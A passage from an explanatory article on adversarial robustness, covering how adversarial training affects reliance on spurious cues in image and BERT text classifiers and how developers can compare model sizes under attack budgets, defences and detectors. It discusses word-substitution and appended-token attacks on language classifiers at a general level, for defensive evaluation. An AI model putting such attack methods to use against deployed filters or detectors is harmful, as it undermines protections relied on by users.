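They then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers, half with an $\ell_2$ limit and half with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. On Waterbirds, they measured how much less accurate each model was on birds against the wrong background than on birds against their usual one. The gap was larger than for an ordinary classifier in all ten $\ell_2$ models and in six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models. On another dataset, replacing each object's background with one from a random class lowered one $\ell_2$ model's accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

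Adversarial training also lowers image models' ordinary accuracy, which could explain some of these losses. To check, Moayeri and colleagues looked at accuracy on images with added noise or blur, which affects objects and backgrounds alike. The adversarially trained models lost only about as much accuracy on these images as their lower ordinary accuracy would predict. They lost more than that on photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions, where the usual correlations don't hold.

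Another of their experiments contradicts a general form of link B. They tinted training images slightly red or green so that the tint predicted the class, and kept the same correlation in the test images. Classifiers trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate under attack. So a spurious cue can protect a model when the attacker's changes are too small to alter the cue, but not when the attacker can type a cue word such as "nobody".

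### Does the same happen with text?

Whether this result carries over to language models is an open question. The theory covers linear regression, and replacing a word is not a small numerical change. An attack that may change only a few words is loosely analogous to the $\ell_1$ limit. A model that spreads its reliance over many words, including topic words such as "pizza", forces the attacker to change more of them, so adversarial training against such an attack might encourage the model to use topic words. The analogy is weaker for an attack that adds ten tokens to the end of a text, because the existing words stay the same.

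Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) provide the closest evidence in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews from either IMDB or MR, whose reviews are shorter, using several kinds of extra training. They then attacked each model with four word-substitution methods and measured its accuracy on unaltered Yelp reviews, which are not about films. The table gives results in per cent for five of the eight versions.

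| Training | Attack success, IMDB | Yelp accuracy, IMDB model | Attack success, MR | Yelp accuracy, MR model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 91.2 | 62.0 | 87.1 |
| Attacked texts (A2T) | 59.5 | 90.0 | 56.1 | 83.6 |
| Attacked texts (BERT-Attack) | 52.6 | 90.0 | 56.1 | 80.4 |
| Texts translated into another language and back | 41.6 | 91.5 | 56.5 | 87.8 |
| Small shifts to word embeddings | 66.2 | 92.1 | 60.5 | 88.2 |

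Training on attacked texts made models harder to attack but less accurate on Yelp reviews. For the film review dataset MR, training on BERT-Attack's edits lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on unedited film reviews and by 6.7 points on Yelp reviews. This is roughly what we would expect if adversarial training had made the model rely more on words that predict sentiment only in film reviews.

Altinisik and colleagues have a different explanation. Word substitutions sometimes change a review's meaning, so some of the attacked texts probably had the wrong label. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because they did not measure reliance on any cue and Yelp reviews differ from film reviews in many ways. A fairly easy next step would be to use a challenge set to test the models trained on attacked texts.

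The table also shows that robustness to new data and robustness to attacks didn't always improve together in these experiments, so one can't be inferred from the other. Back-translation improved both. Shifting the embeddings improved accuracy on Yelp, but for IMDB it made the attacks slightly more successful. Back-translation was also much faster than training on attacked texts, taking about 3.5 hours on IMDB compared with 25 for BERT-Attack.

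### Choosing a model size

The evidence does not support choosing a smaller classifier just because it is smaller. Without a defence, the effect of size on attack success varies from task to task, and smaller fine-tuned models have often relied more on spurious cues than larger ones. A developer has to compare the candidates on the task they will be used for.

Each candidate model should be tested with a fresh attack on the same budget. How to measure that budget depends on the likely attacker. If the classifier will run behind a service that limits how often people can query it, the attack should use the same number of queries on every size. If attackers can download the model, computation is the better measure, and the extra computation needed to attack a larger model counts in its favour. Each size also needs several training runs.

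Developers should also fine-tune the candidate models with the method they plan to use before comparing them. Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned their larger models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. Before any transfer learning, the average attack success rate was 49.5% for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 44.2% for the smaller GPT-2 large, which they had fine-tuned in full. Size or LoRA could explain the difference, so these two numbers alone don't show that size caused it.

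Challenge sets test for a different risk, that ordinary users may trigger a shortcut without meaning to. For a toxicity filter, a useful set would contain both harmless and toxic comments that mention an identity, because a debiasing method can improve results on one kind and worsen them on the other.

The comparison should also include whatever defence the developer plans to use. In Li and colleagues' tests of detectors of machine-written text, one kind of defensive training reversed the order of the base and large versions in all three model families. The table gives an invented example, in per cent, assuming that the defence doesn't change ordinary accuracy.

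| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 92 | 95 |
| Attack success rate, no defence | 50 | 60 |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 46 | 38 |
| Attack success rate after adversarial training | 20 | 12 |
| Accuracy under attack after adversarial training | 73.6 | 83.6 |

A developer who tests only undefended models may choose a small one even though a large one would be more robust after adversarial training. The large model can also be more robust before training and less robust after it, especially if the amount of computation for adversarial training is fixed, because the small model can then go through many more rounds.

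The final test should run a new search for attacks against the defended model and include attacks that its training did not cover, such as strings at the start of the text. If the developer also plans to use a detector, the test should compare the share of attacks that get past both the model and the detector. If two model sizes perform about equally well in these tests, the smaller one is cheaper to run and to retrain when a new attack appears.
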